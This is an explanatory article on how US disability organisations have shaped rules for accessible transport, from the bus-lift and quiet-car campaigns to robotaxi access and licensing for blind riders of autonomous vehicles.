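# Disability organisations and the rules for driverless vehicles and AI

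## Who speaks for disabled people, and how vehicle and AI rules are made

Disability organisations have campaigned over transport technology since the 1970s, first over buses, later over self-driving cars, and more recently over artificial intelligence. Developers often publicly cite benefits to disabled people as a reason to build or permit these technologies. How much say disabled people have had in the rules and designs varies by disability, country and product.

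An autonomous vehicle (AV) can drive without a human driver, at least in some places and conditions. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers on request. Many blind people have trouble with the drivers of ordinary taxis. Claire Stanley, who travels with a guide dog and works for a blind people's organisation in Washington, D.C., wrote in *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence* (2025) that refusals by ride-hailing drivers are "a weekly, if not daily, indignity", although federal law forbids them. "When you don't have a driver, there's no driver to say no," she said of robotaxis in *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Star.

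Someone in a power wheelchair cannot board the same car. Power chairs generally do not fold, and many of their users cannot move to a car seat. They need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV), which they can enter and ride in while staying in their own wheelchair. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US robotaxi business, has no WAV that drives itself. In some cities it sends a WAV with a human driver, as Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles* explains, so wheelchair users do not get the driverless ride that the blind rider valued. In Atlanta in August 2025, John Morris, a travel writer and power-wheelchair user, watched three or four Waymo cars pass his hotel. He said the city had no wheelchair taxis and no substitute service from Waymo. His testimony accompanies the National Council on Disability's *NCD letter to DOT OCR on WAV ground transportation* (2026).

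Waymo's explanation is that it does not make cars. Its spokesperson Matthew Walsh said at a hearing, reported in NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*, that the company had found no electric vehicle that was fully wheelchair-accessible and could also take its equipment. This cannot fully explain the problem, because Amazon's subsidiary Zoox designed its robotaxi from scratch and it cannot take wheelchairs either, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*. Wheelchair-accessible AVs are possible. May Mobility put two in a three-vehicle pilot in Detroit, according to Crowe (2024) in *Detroit launching robotaxi pilot for people with mobility issues*. Running them without staff is harder. New Mobility's *Wheelchair-Accessible Autonomous Vehicles Are Here. Now What?* reports that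 May Mobility planned to keep attendants on its accessible vehicles even after it went driverless, because somebody still had to fasten the wheelchair. Disabled riders disagree about whether robotaxi services should expand before companies solve this.

### The organisations and the government bodies

Blind Americans have two national membership organisations. The National Federation of the Blind (NFB) dates from 1940, and former NFB members founded the American Council of the Blind (ACB), Stanley's employer, in 1961. Paralyzed Veterans of America (PVA) has about 16,000 members, all veterans with spinal cord injuries or disorders. Most use wheelchairs, scooters or similar devices. United Spinal Association represents people with these conditions whether or not they served in the armed forces.

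The American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD) is a cross-disability organisation, meaning it speaks for people with many kinds of disability. It runs a coalition on AVs. AAPD's *We Will Ride* lists the NFB, the ACB, PVA and United Spinal among its members, and Uber, Waymo and Zoox as funders. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) is a law and policy centre whose staff bring lawsuits and write legislative proposals. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (CCD) is a coalition of national organisations that lobbies on federal policy.

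Coalitions make it easier for Congress to hear one position, but they can make agreement look wider than it is. Twenty organisations, including the ACB, PVA, AAPD, DREDF and United Spinal, signed the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities' *Accessibility Considerations to Ensure Access and Safety for Disabled Travelers* (2025), a letter to the congressional committees in charge of AV bills. The NFB did not sign it. A missing signature proves little by itself, since organisations miss deadlines, but the letter can't be taken as the view of every organised blind person.

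Two federal agencies are easy to confuse with these groups because they work on the same subjects and often reach similar conclusions. The National Council on Disability (NCD) advises the president, Congress and other agencies. It cannot make rules, so when it concluded that robotaxi fleets should include a set percentage of WAVs, it wrote to the Department of Transportation in June 2026 to recommend a regulation and ask for a meeting. The US Access Board writes accessibility guidelines for buildings, buses, trains and pavements. Federal law reserves a majority of its public seats for disabled people. In its letter, CCD requests that Congress order the Board to write standards for AVs, because no federal accessibility standards exist for AV passenger cars.

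### Laws, regulations and voluntary standards

Legislatures pass laws. Agencies issue regulations under authority that a law gives them, and companies must obey both. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues a final rule with its reasons. It must respond to significant comments but need not follow them. Professional and industry bodies write voluntary standards, which companies may ignore unless a law, regulation or contract makes them compulsory.

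An accessibility standard, meaning a written technical requirement for making something usable by disabled people, may be binding or voluntary, and its label doesn't show which. The Access Board's guidelines for vehicles bind transport operators only after the Department of Transportation adopts them. The industry workshop report and the list of existing standards to which the department refers AV designers have no legal force, as the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities complained.

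SAE International, a professional body of engineers, publishes the voluntary standard that nearly everyone uses to describe driving automation. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 car helps with both while the human keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the system drives in certain conditions, but a human must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over within a defined area and set of conditions, and a Level 5 system could drive anywhere a person could. Robotaxis without a human driver are Level 4. The line between Levels 3 and 4 is the important one for blind people, because at Level 3 and below someone in the car must be able to drive. The levels describe only who does the driving, so a Level 4 car may still have no ramp for wheelchair users.

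The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which Congress passed in 1990, largely explains the difference between Stanley's position and Morris's. Title III, which covers private businesses, forbids a transport company to refuse a passenger because of a guide dog or a wheelchair that folds into the boot. It does not oblige a taxi company to own a car that a power wheelchair can enter. According to the government's explanation of the regulation, included in the National Council on Disability (NCD) letter, a company that buys vans must buy accessible ones or show that it provides equivalent service, but a company that buys only ordinary cars "need never obtain an accessible vehicle". Ride-hailing developed within this gap in the law, and the NCD found that Uber and Lyft provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles in only about ten US cities. Removing the driver therefore helps guide-dog users, because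 drivers violate their right to be carried, but it does nothing for power-wheelchair users, who never had a right to an accessible car.

A separate body of law, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), sets binding US rules on how manufacturers must build vehicles and how those vehicles must perform. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the standards. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars anyone from selling a new vehicle that fails to meet them. Several of the standards are written for vehicles with a human driver, a steering wheel and pedals.

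A company that wants to leave those out can apply for an exemption, which is federal permission to sell or run a limited number of vehicles that do not meet some safety standards. The U.S. Code's *49 USC 30113* sets the usual limit at 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The government must also find that the exemption serves the public interest, and an applicant can cite benefits to disabled people in support. NHTSA (2026) gave Zoox an exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Smart Cities Dive reported that it covers 2,500 vehicles a year, while ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives 2,500 over the two years. The yearly figure matches the wording of the statute.

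Exemptions matter to disability organisations because an agency can attach conditions to them. Waymo has not needed an exemption because its cars are ordinary production models with steering wheels and pedals. NHTSA is also rewriting the FMVSS for AVs, and it expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has finished. If that happens, disability organisations would also have fewer chances to bargain over access through other companies' exemptions.

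States license drivers and permit robotaxi services, and many cities regulate taxis. Federal law can preempt, or displace, state and city rules on the same matter. Where an FMVSS covers an aspect of vehicle performance, a state may not set a different standard. States can override cities in much the same way. Florida kept control of ride-hailing rules, and Morris testified that neither Uber nor Lyft operates any WAVs there. *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These*, published on Morris's website Wheelchair Travel, warns that state AV laws are following the same pattern.

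The United States has no equivalent of the FMVSS for AI in general. Older laws such as the ADA apply to how employers and transport companies use AI systems, and voluntary standards cover much of the rest. The European Union passed an AI Act in 2024, but the Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. If the EU has formally accepted their standards, a company that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

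### Degrees of influence

Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969 after working on federal programmes for poor city districts. Her ladder has eight rungs: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She classed consultation as tokenism when nothing obliged officials to act on what they heard. She was writing about public programmes, so her rungs do not fit product testing or lawsuits very well. A six-step scale adapted from her idea covers those too.

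1. Being cited. A company or official names disabled people as beneficiaries. Waymo has used blind riders' experiences in publicity campaigns to counter bad impressions of its cars, as The Star reported. A group can be at this step without anyone having asked its opinion.
2. Being consulted. Consultation is a formal invitation to comment on a draft rule, with no duty to follow the comments. The listening sessions that federal departments have held on AVs are a looser version.
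3. Testing a product. Waymo was asking blind people for feedback in 2016, by the account of an NFB member from Arizona in the National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*. Waymo (2022) later announced a network of disability organisations for user research and product testing. Testers can improve an app, but often somebody else has already chosen the car.
4. Holding a committee seat. A Washington, D.C. bill on taxis and ride-hailing would keep an advisory committee on which the disability advocacy community has at least half the seats, according to Davidson (2026), in *AAPD and DREDF Welcome D.C. Council’s First Vote on For-Hire Transportation Accessibility*. The committee would advise the city's regulator and could not overrule it.
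5. Drafting text. CCD sent Congress its own draft bill on access to AVs along with its letter of December 2025. A draft like that is only a demand until a legislator puts some of its words into a bill.
6. Being able to enforce or block. A person or organisation at this step can take a company to court, or can stop a rule or product from going ahead.

The order is approximate. A tester who gets a feature built may achieve more than a committee member whose advice the regulator sets aside. Enforcement also varies in strength. A disabled passenger who sues a company under Title III can win a court order but no damages, whereas the Justice Department can seek money for the people affected. If a company's terms of service require private arbitration, the passenger may never reach a court, so CCD wants Congress to prohibit such clauses for AVs.

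Article 4(3) of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities obliges states to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, including children, through their representative organisations. The duty applies to laws and policies that carry out the convention and to other decisions that concern disabled people. Actively involving people means more than inviting them to comment. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the convention explained that states should consult organisations that disabled people themselves lead and govern, as distinct from those that provide services for them. The NFB and PVA easily fit that description. Broad coalitions tend to include both kinds, and Easterseals, which signed the CCD letter, is mainly a service provider. Article 4(3) binds Britain and the European Union. The United States signed the convention in 2009 but never ratified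 it, so American organisations cannot rely on it at home. The duty falls on states, so a company designing a robotaxi has no direct obligation under the article.

Showing that an organisation had influence requires a dated demand, a later change in a text or a design, and evidence connecting the two. Shared wording is good evidence, and so is an official's statement of why a rule changed. Timing alone is weak evidence, because companies and regulators often have their own reasons for doing what a campaigner wants.

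Members of the National Federation of the Blind (NFB) spent years reporting refused rides to ride-hailing companies and the Justice Department. On 11 September 2025 the department sued Uber under Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act. In *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million*, the NFB says those reports had "borne fruit". The lawsuit gives that claim some support, since the department wants the $125 million for people who had already complained to Uber or to the department. It is harder to know whether the department would have sued without the NFB's campaign. In March 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether Uber had broken the law, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc*.

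Evidence linking product features to requests from disabled people is often missing. For example, Waymo's app can make a waiting car play a melody, which a blind rider can follow to the door. Blind testers may well have asked for this, but *Accessibility features*, the company's help page describing the melody, has no information about who proposed it or when.

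## Earlier campaigns over bus lifts and quiet cars, from the 1970s to 2016

Before robotaxis were in service, disabled Americans twice campaigned to change how manufacturers build vehicles, and both times they largely succeeded. Wheelchair users wanted to board city buses, which took about twenty years of protests and lawsuits against a hostile industry. Blind pedestrians wanted to hear hybrid and electric cars coming. They won a law much faster, with carmakers' help, but it took another ten years for all new cars to comply.

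### A bus that nobody would build

In December 1970 the federal government announced Transbus, a programme to replace the high-floored American city bus with a low-floored one, to make boarding easier and win back passengers. Three manufacturers (AM General, General Motors and Flxible) built nine prototypes for $28 million. Full access for wheelchair users became a goal only after Congress passed the Rehabilitation Act in 1973. Section 504 of that law bars discrimination against disabled people in any programme that receives federal money, which cities relied on to buy buses. The manufacturers added ramps or lifts, and passengers in four cities tried the prototypes in 1974 and 1975.

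The Transbus floor had to be 22 inches above the road, which was difficult because it required new axles, brakes and suspension. General Motors had meanwhile developed a new bus that still had steps. In July 1976 the head of the federal transit agency called 22 inches impractical and let cities spend federal money on buses like GM's. Transportation Secretary Brock Adams reversed this in May 1977 and ordered that, from autumn 1979, federal money would go only to buses that met the Transbus specification. Los Angeles, Miami and Philadelphia jointly invited bids for 530 of them in January 1979, but had received none when bidding closed in May.

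General Motors had decided that the requirements were impossible to meet. Flxible put the price at $230,000 a bus, compared with $120,000 for the existing kind, and its president objected that cities would get a heavier bus that used more fuel and had fewer seats. Much of the dispute was about who should pay for development. Suppliers did not want to design special axles for such a small market, and the tender left the bidder with most of the risk. In 1975 the government had also cancelled the larger trial fleet it had planned to use to develop the parts. The Department of Transportation could refuse to subsidise other buses but could not make a company build the Transbus, and it suspended the requirement in August 1979.

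### Denver, July 1978

Denver's transit agency, the Regional Transportation District (RTD), was buying more than 200 buses and did not plan to put lifts on them. In 1978 only ten of its 213 buses had any wheelchair access, according to the Colorado Virtual Library's *Who Were the Gang of 19*. The people left without transport included young adults who had recently moved from nursing homes into their own flats. Wade Blank, a non-disabled Presbyterian minister, had co-founded the Atlantis Community to help them move. He joined a lawsuit against RTD over the lifts and lost.

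Michigan Public's *In 1978, they stopped buses — and helped launch a disability rights movement* (2026) describes the protest that followed. On 5 July 1978 George Roberts, an Atlantis resident, asked to board a bus in his wheelchair. The driver shut the door, and eighteen others moved into the street and surrounded the bus. When a second bus tried to get past, they trapped it too. The group, now called the Gang of 19, stayed for about 24 hours, and some slept on the asphalt. Police cars, the jail and the courtroom were inaccessible, so the police arrested two of the wheelchair users' attendants instead of the wheelchair users themselves. A judge later dismissed the charges because the police had enforced the law selectively.

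Michigan Public reports the chant as "We want to ride", while Force's history for the Denver Public Library gives it as "We will ride!" The second version lasted, and AAPD named its current programme on autonomous vehicles after it.

RTD eventually agreed to pay for lifts on the new buses. Colorado Virtual Library describes the agreement as the settlement of an appeal, so the lawsuit mattered as well as the blockade, which usually gets the credit. In mid-1978 the federal government had also proposed a national rule that would require lifts. It is hard to say how much each of the three contributed to RTD's decision.

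### The lift mandate and its defeat in court

In 1976 the Department of Transportation issued its first rule on the subject, which required only "special efforts" from cities. A city could run door-to-door vans for disabled people and leave its buses as they were. In 1978 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which coordinated section 504 across the government, issued guidelines that allowed separate services only where equal opportunity required them. The Department of Transportation considered itself bound by these guidelines and wrote a new rule, as the federal appeals court in Washington recounted in *American Public Transit Association v. Lewis* (1981).

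The department issued the new rule on 31 May 1979, the same month that the Transbus tender failed. Every bus that a federally funded system bought after 2 July 1979 had to have a wheelchair lift. Within ten years, half the buses on each system had to be accessible. Subways had to add elevators at key stations, although operators of existing rail systems could apply for a waiver if they worked with disabled people's organisations to plan an equally good alternative. Bus operators could not get waivers, and the department refused a request from Erie, Pennsylvania.

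The American Public Transit Association (APTA), the trade body for bus and rail operators, sued within a month, together with eleven of its members. A lift added $12,000 to $15,000 to the price of a bus, of which the federal government then paid 80 per cent. The department expected the whole rule, including rail, to cost local authorities $460 million over 30 years, while APTA expected more than $4.5 billion. With the federal share included, the department estimated a total of $3.2 billion and the Congressional Budget Office $7.1 billion. Part of this gap arose because the department had counted only the costs beyond those of a fleet of Transbuses, and the Transbus project had failed. Critics outside the industry also objected, including Clark, who complained in *Regulation Gone Amok* that agencies would cost taxpayers "many billions of dollars" in carrying out one sentence of law.

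APTA lost in the U.S. District Court in *American Public Trans. Ass'n v. Goldschmidt*, where the American Coalition of Citizens with Disabilities took part as a friend of the court. APTA won on appeal on 26 May 1981. The appeals court based its ruling on *Southeastern Community College v. Davis*, which the Supreme Court had decided after the department issued its rule. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a deaf woman whom a nursing course had rejected, holding that section 504 forbids discrimination but does not oblige institutions to make substantial changes to their programmes.

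The D.C. Circuit accepted that a transit system might break the law by refusing to take "modest, affirmative steps", but thought that requiring a lift on every new bus and elevators in old subways went far beyond that. It left open whether the government could require lifts under two transport funding laws. The court found that the department had relied mainly on section 504, and sent the rule back for a fresh explanation. Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but doubted that a bus system was like a nursing course. Steps on a bus keep wheelchair users out even if the company doesn't intend it, and Edwards wrote that it is much harder in public transport to avoid discriminating without taking some positive action.

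The new Transportation Secretary, Drew Lewis, did not want to save the rule. He said the next day that cities could serve disabled people "in a far less expensive way" than by making whole systems accessible (Lewis, 1981, *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Drew Lewis*).

### From the court defeat to the ADA

By then the Denver protesters had begun to organise nationally through their group, ADAPT, whose name originally stood for American Disabled for Accessible Public Transit. According to Force, its members travelled the country to protest against APTA and individual bus companies. In 1984 disabled protesters blocked a street in Chicago because the city's transit authority was buying 363 buses without lifts. Each wore a name tag reading "My name is Rosa Parks", according to the American Bar Association (2007). ADAPT also went to court. In the Third Circuit case *ADAPT v. Skinner*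 (1989), it and the Eastern Paralyzed Veterans Association of Pennsylvania both opposed the Transportation Secretary.

In March 1990 disabled activists left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol to press for the ADA. The Act became law that July and required new public buses to be accessible, so operators could no longer argue, as they had in 1981, that Congress had never required it. The Act also settled the old dispute over whether to provide accessible buses or separate vans. Operators must buy accessible buses and also run a door-to-door service for people who cannot use them. Passengers made 68 million trips on these services in 1990 and 209 million in 2019, according to APTA's *ADA 30th Anniversary Fact Sheet*.

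Because the duty applied to new buses, access spread as operators replaced old ones. About 35 per cent of the national transit fleet had accessible features in 1990, according to the article *Transportation Policy*. The official series, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *ADA Lift- or Ramp-Equipped Transit Buses*, begins a little later and gives 52.2 per cent for 1993 and 66.8 per cent for 1996. The bureau's figure for 2001 is 87.2 per cent, and APTA's for 2019 is 99.8 per cent. The CCD Transportation Task Force's *Autonomous Vehicle Principles* (2022) gives the share of public buses with ramps as 99 per cent, which is about right if "ramps" includes lifts.

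Campaigners now use this history against AV companies. Tyson (2025), in *DREDF Remarks on Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, recalled that industry and government had often called lifts impossible or too expensive and claimed that separate services would be cheaper. She expects no accessible AVs unless the law requires them. The bus figures show that lifts were possible. They also partly support her view that a legal requirement is needed, although a third of the fleet had become accessible before the ADA, with cities such as Denver and Seattle well ahead.

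It is harder to judge whether lifts were too expensive. In 1979 the department estimated that the bus part of its rule would cost $2 billion over 30 years. *Transportation Policy* reports that the department's 1990 estimate for lift-equipped buses under the ADA was $675 million to $735 million. But the later figure discounts future spending to its present value, and many buses already had lifts by then, so the drop does not prove that the operators had exaggerated.

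### Cars that blind pedestrians could not hear

A white cane or a guide dog helps a blind person to avoid obstacles. For most other information about a street, blind people depend on hearing. They listen to moving traffic to judge when to cross and to keep a straight line while crossing, and an idling engine in a driveway warns them that a car may pull out. A hybrid or electric car at low speed makes much less of this noise. (At higher speeds tyres and wind make most of the sound, so the difference disappears.)

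In 2011, the National Federation of the Blind (NFB) sent a memorandum explaining how blind people travel to NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety agency. NHTSA's rule, *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016), cites that memorandum as the source for its own account of how blind people travel, which is unusually direct evidence of the NFB's influence.

The campaign was several years old by then. Representatives of blind people had sat with carmakers and NHTSA in a working group of SAE, the engineers' body, since August 2007. NHTSA held a public meeting in June 2008 and then began its own research. In listening tests it published in 2010, people noticed approaching petrol cars sooner than hybrids in every situation except when the cars were slowing down. They noticed hybrids sooner then because the braking system made a distinctive noise.

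The crash data were less clear. NHTSA's first study, in 2009, used police records from 12 states. Pedestrian crashes made up 77 of the 8,387 crashes involving hybrids (0.92 per cent) and 3,578 of the 559,703 involving comparable petrol cars (0.64 per cent). The hybrid rate was about 40 per cent higher. The gap narrowed as the agency added states and years, and in its final analysis a hybrid was 1.18 times as likely as a petrol car to hit a pedestrian. That figure is adjusted for city size, driver age, vehicle age and some other factors.

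Carmakers and others questioned whether quietness was the cause, suggesting that people might drive hybrids more often in places with many pedestrians. NHTSA could not rule this out completely, because it did not know how many miles hybrids travelled and had too few hybrids with added sound to compare. Its records also did not show whether any of the injured pedestrians were blind. Deaths did not follow the same pattern as injuries. In 2008 hybrids and electric cars killed 0.85 pedestrians per 100,000 registered vehicles, against 1.57 for petrol cars. NHTSA replied that most pedestrian deaths happen at speeds where all cars are equally loud, and it based its case on injuries alone.

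Congress had already decided that there would be a rule by the time these arguments reached the agency. In May 2010 the NFB and the ACB agreed the wording of a bill with the two main carmakers' associations. It became the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act, which President Obama signed on 4 January 2011. The Act ordered NHTSA to write a safety standard for an "alert sound" that would let pedestrians work out a vehicle's presence, direction, location and operation. The sound had to come on automatically, and carmakers could not fit a switch to turn it off. Vehicles of the same make and model had to have the same sound or set of sounds. Congress left the acoustics to NHTSA and gave it three years to write the standard.

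The resulting standard, FMVSS 141, covers hybrid and electric cars, vans and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds, as well as small low-speed vehicles. They must make a sound at up to 30 km/h (18.6 mph), in reverse, and when stationary unless in park. The sound must get louder as the vehicle speeds up. The standard sets minimum sound levels within narrow ranges of pitch called one-third octave bands. A carmaker can meet the minimum in four bands that are not next to each other, between 315 and 5,000 hertz. Alternatively, it can use two bands, one below 1,000 hertz and one at or above it, which must also reach a combined level. Spreading the sound across bands makes it less likely that street noise will drown out all of it. NHTSA's stricter 2013 draft required eight bands and a pitch that rose with speed, and it also covered heavy vehicles and motorcycles.

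NHTSA estimated that the standard would prevent 2,390 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists over the lifetime of model year 2020 vehicles. It put the benefits at about $320 million and the costs at about $42 million. The injury estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that sound accounts for the whole difference in injury rates between hybrids and petrol cars. The benefits would still exceed the costs if the standard prevented only a quarter as many injuries.

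Congress had wanted the rule by January 2014, but NHTSA published it almost three years late, on 14 December 2016. A freeze on new regulations under the incoming Trump administration then moved its effective date from February to September 2017, according to NTEA's *FMVSS 141* (2017). The rule had given carmakers until September 2019 to comply fully. After they petitioned, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 141* (2018) changed the timetable, and Shop Owner's *Automakers Must Make ‘Quiet Vehicles’ Noisier By 2020, Says NHTSA* gave the new date as September 2020. After an emergency petition from the carmakers' alliance, NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2020) put off full compliance until March 2021. But the agency did not give way on everything, and in 2022 it dropped a proposal to let drivers choose among several alert sounds, according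 to NASDPTS's *NHTSA Final Rule on HEV Sound Requirements* (2022).

### Why the quiet-car campaign met less resistance

Cost probably explains most of the difference. A lift added between 10 and 13 per cent to the price of a $120,000 bus, and bus operators sued. NHTSA estimated that adding a speaker system cost about $130 for a hybrid that had none of the parts and $55 for an electric car. The agency also assumed that makers of ordinary electric cars would have added sounds without a law. Carmakers therefore gave up little by agreeing to the bill, and they got a single national standard for something many of them were going to do anyway. They still asked for more time once the rule existed.

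Both campaigns could also state exactly what they wanted in terms an engineer could test. But it mattered how much of the vehicle had to change. Transbus needed a new chassis, and no manufacturer would build it. A lift could go on a bus that manufacturers already made, or even one that a city already owned. People who want wheelchair-accessible robotaxis face a problem more like the bus campaigners', because a ramp and room for a power chair affect the body of the car, unlike the speaker added to a quiet car.

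The wording of the law mattered in both cases. The 1979 lift rule relied on a general ban on discrimination, and it failed in court because judges read the ban narrowly. The ADA and the 2010 Act specified what Congress wanted, so opponents had a much weaker argument that an agency had exceeded its powers.

The deadline in the 2010 Act proved weak. NHTSA missed it, and because the Act counted the carmakers' time from publication of the rule, each month of delay gave them another month to sell silent cars. The ADA instead applied its requirement to each purchase of a new bus, so an operator could put off buying buses but could not buy an inaccessible one while waiting for a rule to be finished.

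## Driving licences and exemptions in driverless-car law, 2011–2023

In driverless-car law, disability organisations first sought a rule about the person inside the car, whereas their campaigns over bus lifts and quiet cars were about how manufacturers build vehicles. State licensing rules are written for drivers who can see, so a blind person alone in a self-driving car might need a licence that no state would issue. Blind people's organisations wanted legislators to prohibit such a requirement. Companies had little reason to object, since the requirement would exclude potential customers. A Senate bill included the demand by 2017, and both parties' House drafts included it by 2023. Wheelchair users, who also needed a different kind of car, got much less of what they wanted into the same texts.

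### Daytona and Google's demonstration rides

On 29 January 2011 Mark Riccobono, a blind man who directed technology programmes for the National Federation of the Blind (NFB), drove a Ford Escape hybrid round 1.5 miles of the Daytona International Speedway. Laser sensors scanned the surroundings, and a computer turned their readings into a three-dimensional map. Vibrating gloves signalled which way to steer, and a vibrating strip on the seat signalled when to speed up, slow down or stop. Riccobono avoided obstacles, including some that came at random from a van in front, and later overtook the van (NFB, *Blind Man Drives Car Independently*, 2011). The NFB had invited universities and developers to build such equipment through its Blind Driver Challenge, and only a team from Virginia Tech had accepted.

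Riccobono drove the car himself, as it was not autonomous, and went no faster than 25 or 30 mph. The NFB's point was that driving requires information and that sight is only one way to get it. Driving on a closed course at that speed is very different from driving in city traffic, but the event helps to explain the NFB's later lobbying, which was about a blind person's right to operate a vehicle as well as to ride in one. Ten years later, as the NFB's president, Riccobono made two demands in *Don't exclude the blind from the benefits of AV technology*, published in The Hill: that states not require eyesight for a licence to operate an AV, and that blind people be able to use the controls. He wanted both because a blind person with a licence cannot use a car that works only by touchscreen, and cannot use an accessible car if the law forbids it.

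In 2012 Google published a video of one of its self-driving cars taking a blind man to collect his dry cleaning, according to Government Technology. The man was Steve Mahan, director of the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center in California. In 2015 Mahan rode alone round Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Insurance Journal. The rides made blind people a claimed beneficiary of the technology, meaning a group whose gain companies or officials publicly cite as a reason to build or permit it. Mahan had his own reasons for taking part, and told the BBC that in America "getting a driver's license is a rite of passage".

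### The National Council on Disability's model laws

Mahan's remark appears in the National Council on Disability's *Self-Driving Cars* (2015), which turned the licensing demand into draft legislation. Susan Henderson and Marilyn Golden of the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), a campaigning organisation, researched and wrote the report, and the council, a federal agency, published it under its own name.

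The NCD used an older NHTSA scale of automation, whose top level, Level 4, meant a car that needed no driver at any point in a trip. The NCD saw no reason for anyone in such a car to hold a licence. Its model federal bill was more cautious and let states require some sort of licence, provided disabled people could get it. The government would withhold 10 per cent of federal highway money from any state that discriminated against disabled people when licensing them to use Level 4 cars. Congress had put the same kind of pressure on states over the drinking age. The NCD also liked a model state law by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, which offered an "automation-only license" to people who could not get an ordinary one because of a physical disability. It wanted the word "physical" removed so that people with other kinds of disability would qualify.

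Besides the licensing rule, the NCD wanted Congress to require full accessibility in all AVs for common and public use, have the Access Board write standards, and set up a disability advisory committee. It also recommended loans and tax credits to help disabled people afford the cars. The 2017 bills included the licensing rule and a version of the committee, but not the duty to build accessible vehicles.

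The NCD also worried about how the promises would affect existing transport. The city council of Sunnyvale, California, had voted 4–3 against bus lanes that would have cut some journeys nearly in half, and more than one member said that self-driving cars would make such investment irrelevant. The NCD expected cars that disabled non-drivers could use to arrive some time between 2020 and 2035. Disabled people depend heavily on public transport, so they risked going without better buses for years before any replacement arrived.

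### California requires a driver, then changes its mind

Six weeks after the NCD's report, California proposed the kind of rule that the NCD had argued against. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already allowed companies to test AVs with a driver, and was now writing rules for public use. Its draft required an operator with a driving licence and a special certificate, who would have to watch the car at all times, take over if the technology failed, and take responsibility for any traffic violations. The draft excluded cars that could run with no driver. The department explained in its *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015) that manufacturers needed more experience of testing those cars on public roads, and promised to deal with them in later rules.

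Blind people objected at a public workshop in Sacramento on 28 January 2016, where the DMV had hoped for a technical discussion of legal wording. Jessie Lorenz, who is blind, used public transport to take her four-year-old daughter to preschool and had tried Google's car. "Please don't leave my family out in the waiting room," she told officials. Pritchard (2016), in *Regulators get input—sort of—on self-driving car rollout*, described blind advocates as the most vocal speakers, although they had not been central to the debate before. The DMV's attorney, Brian Soublet, answered that the department appreciated the possible benefits for disabled people but had to concentrate on the safety of all motorists.

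Google sided with the blind advocates. Chris Urmson, who led its self-driving project, warned against assuming that a person behind the wheel would make the cars safer, and said Google would not offer its car in California under the draft. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog thought the DMV had got it "exactly right". The DMV's caution was reasonable, since no company was yet saying that its cars were ready. A driver requirement makes sense for cars that still need a human to take over, but the draft would also have kept out of the market cars that don't.

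In March 2017 the California DMV proposed to let companies test and deploy cars with nobody in the driving seat. For testing, it defined a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle. A passenger would therefore do nothing that required a driving licence. The department had considered keeping the ban on driverless testing, but decided against it because the technology had advanced quickly and because the department wanted to start testing vehicles "that could provide mobility options" (*Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2017).

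The California DMV then received 86 written comments and heard 28 speakers at a hearing in April. Most of the commenters and speakers listed in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) were companies, trade associations, insurers and cities, and the Society for the Blind was the only disability organisation. The state approved the final rule on 26 February 2018, and the DMV could begin approving permits on 2 April, according to O'Melveny's *California Finalizes Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

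Lorenz and the others got the change they had asked for, but it is hard to show that they caused it. The phrase "mobility options" fits their argument but could apply to anyone who does not drive. Google and the carmakers also wanted the change, and the DMV had promised in 2015 to write rules for driverless cars eventually. Blind speakers probably made the decision easier to defend.

### An estimate of two million jobs

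In January 2017, before Congress had a bill, two organisations estimated what disabled people might gain from driverless cars. The main estimate in the Ruderman Family Foundation's *The Ruderman White Paper* (2017) was 2 million employment opportunities. The paper also estimated savings of $19 billion a year in health care costs from missed appointments, as reported in Autoblog's *Self-driving cars could be a boon for Americans with disabilities* (2017).

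The foundation, which campaigns on disability, produced the paper with Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), which campaigns for energy independence and was lobbying hard for AVs at the time. One of the three authors, Henry Claypool, worked on disability policy at the University of California, San Francisco. The other two, Amitai Bin-Nun and Jeff Gerlach, worked for SAFE, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *New Study Reveals Self-Driving Cars Could Open 2 Million Employment Opportunities* (2017). The paper called it a "needless restriction" to require a licence from passengers in a car that needs no human help. The companies and the NFB took the same position.

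SAFE's interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but news outlets repeated the first one loosely. Autoblog wrote that 2 million more disabled people would be able to get to work, and Insurance Journal wrote of better job prospects for some 2 million. The paper's phrase was "employment opportunities", and a person who can reach a workplace still needs an employer willing to hire them.

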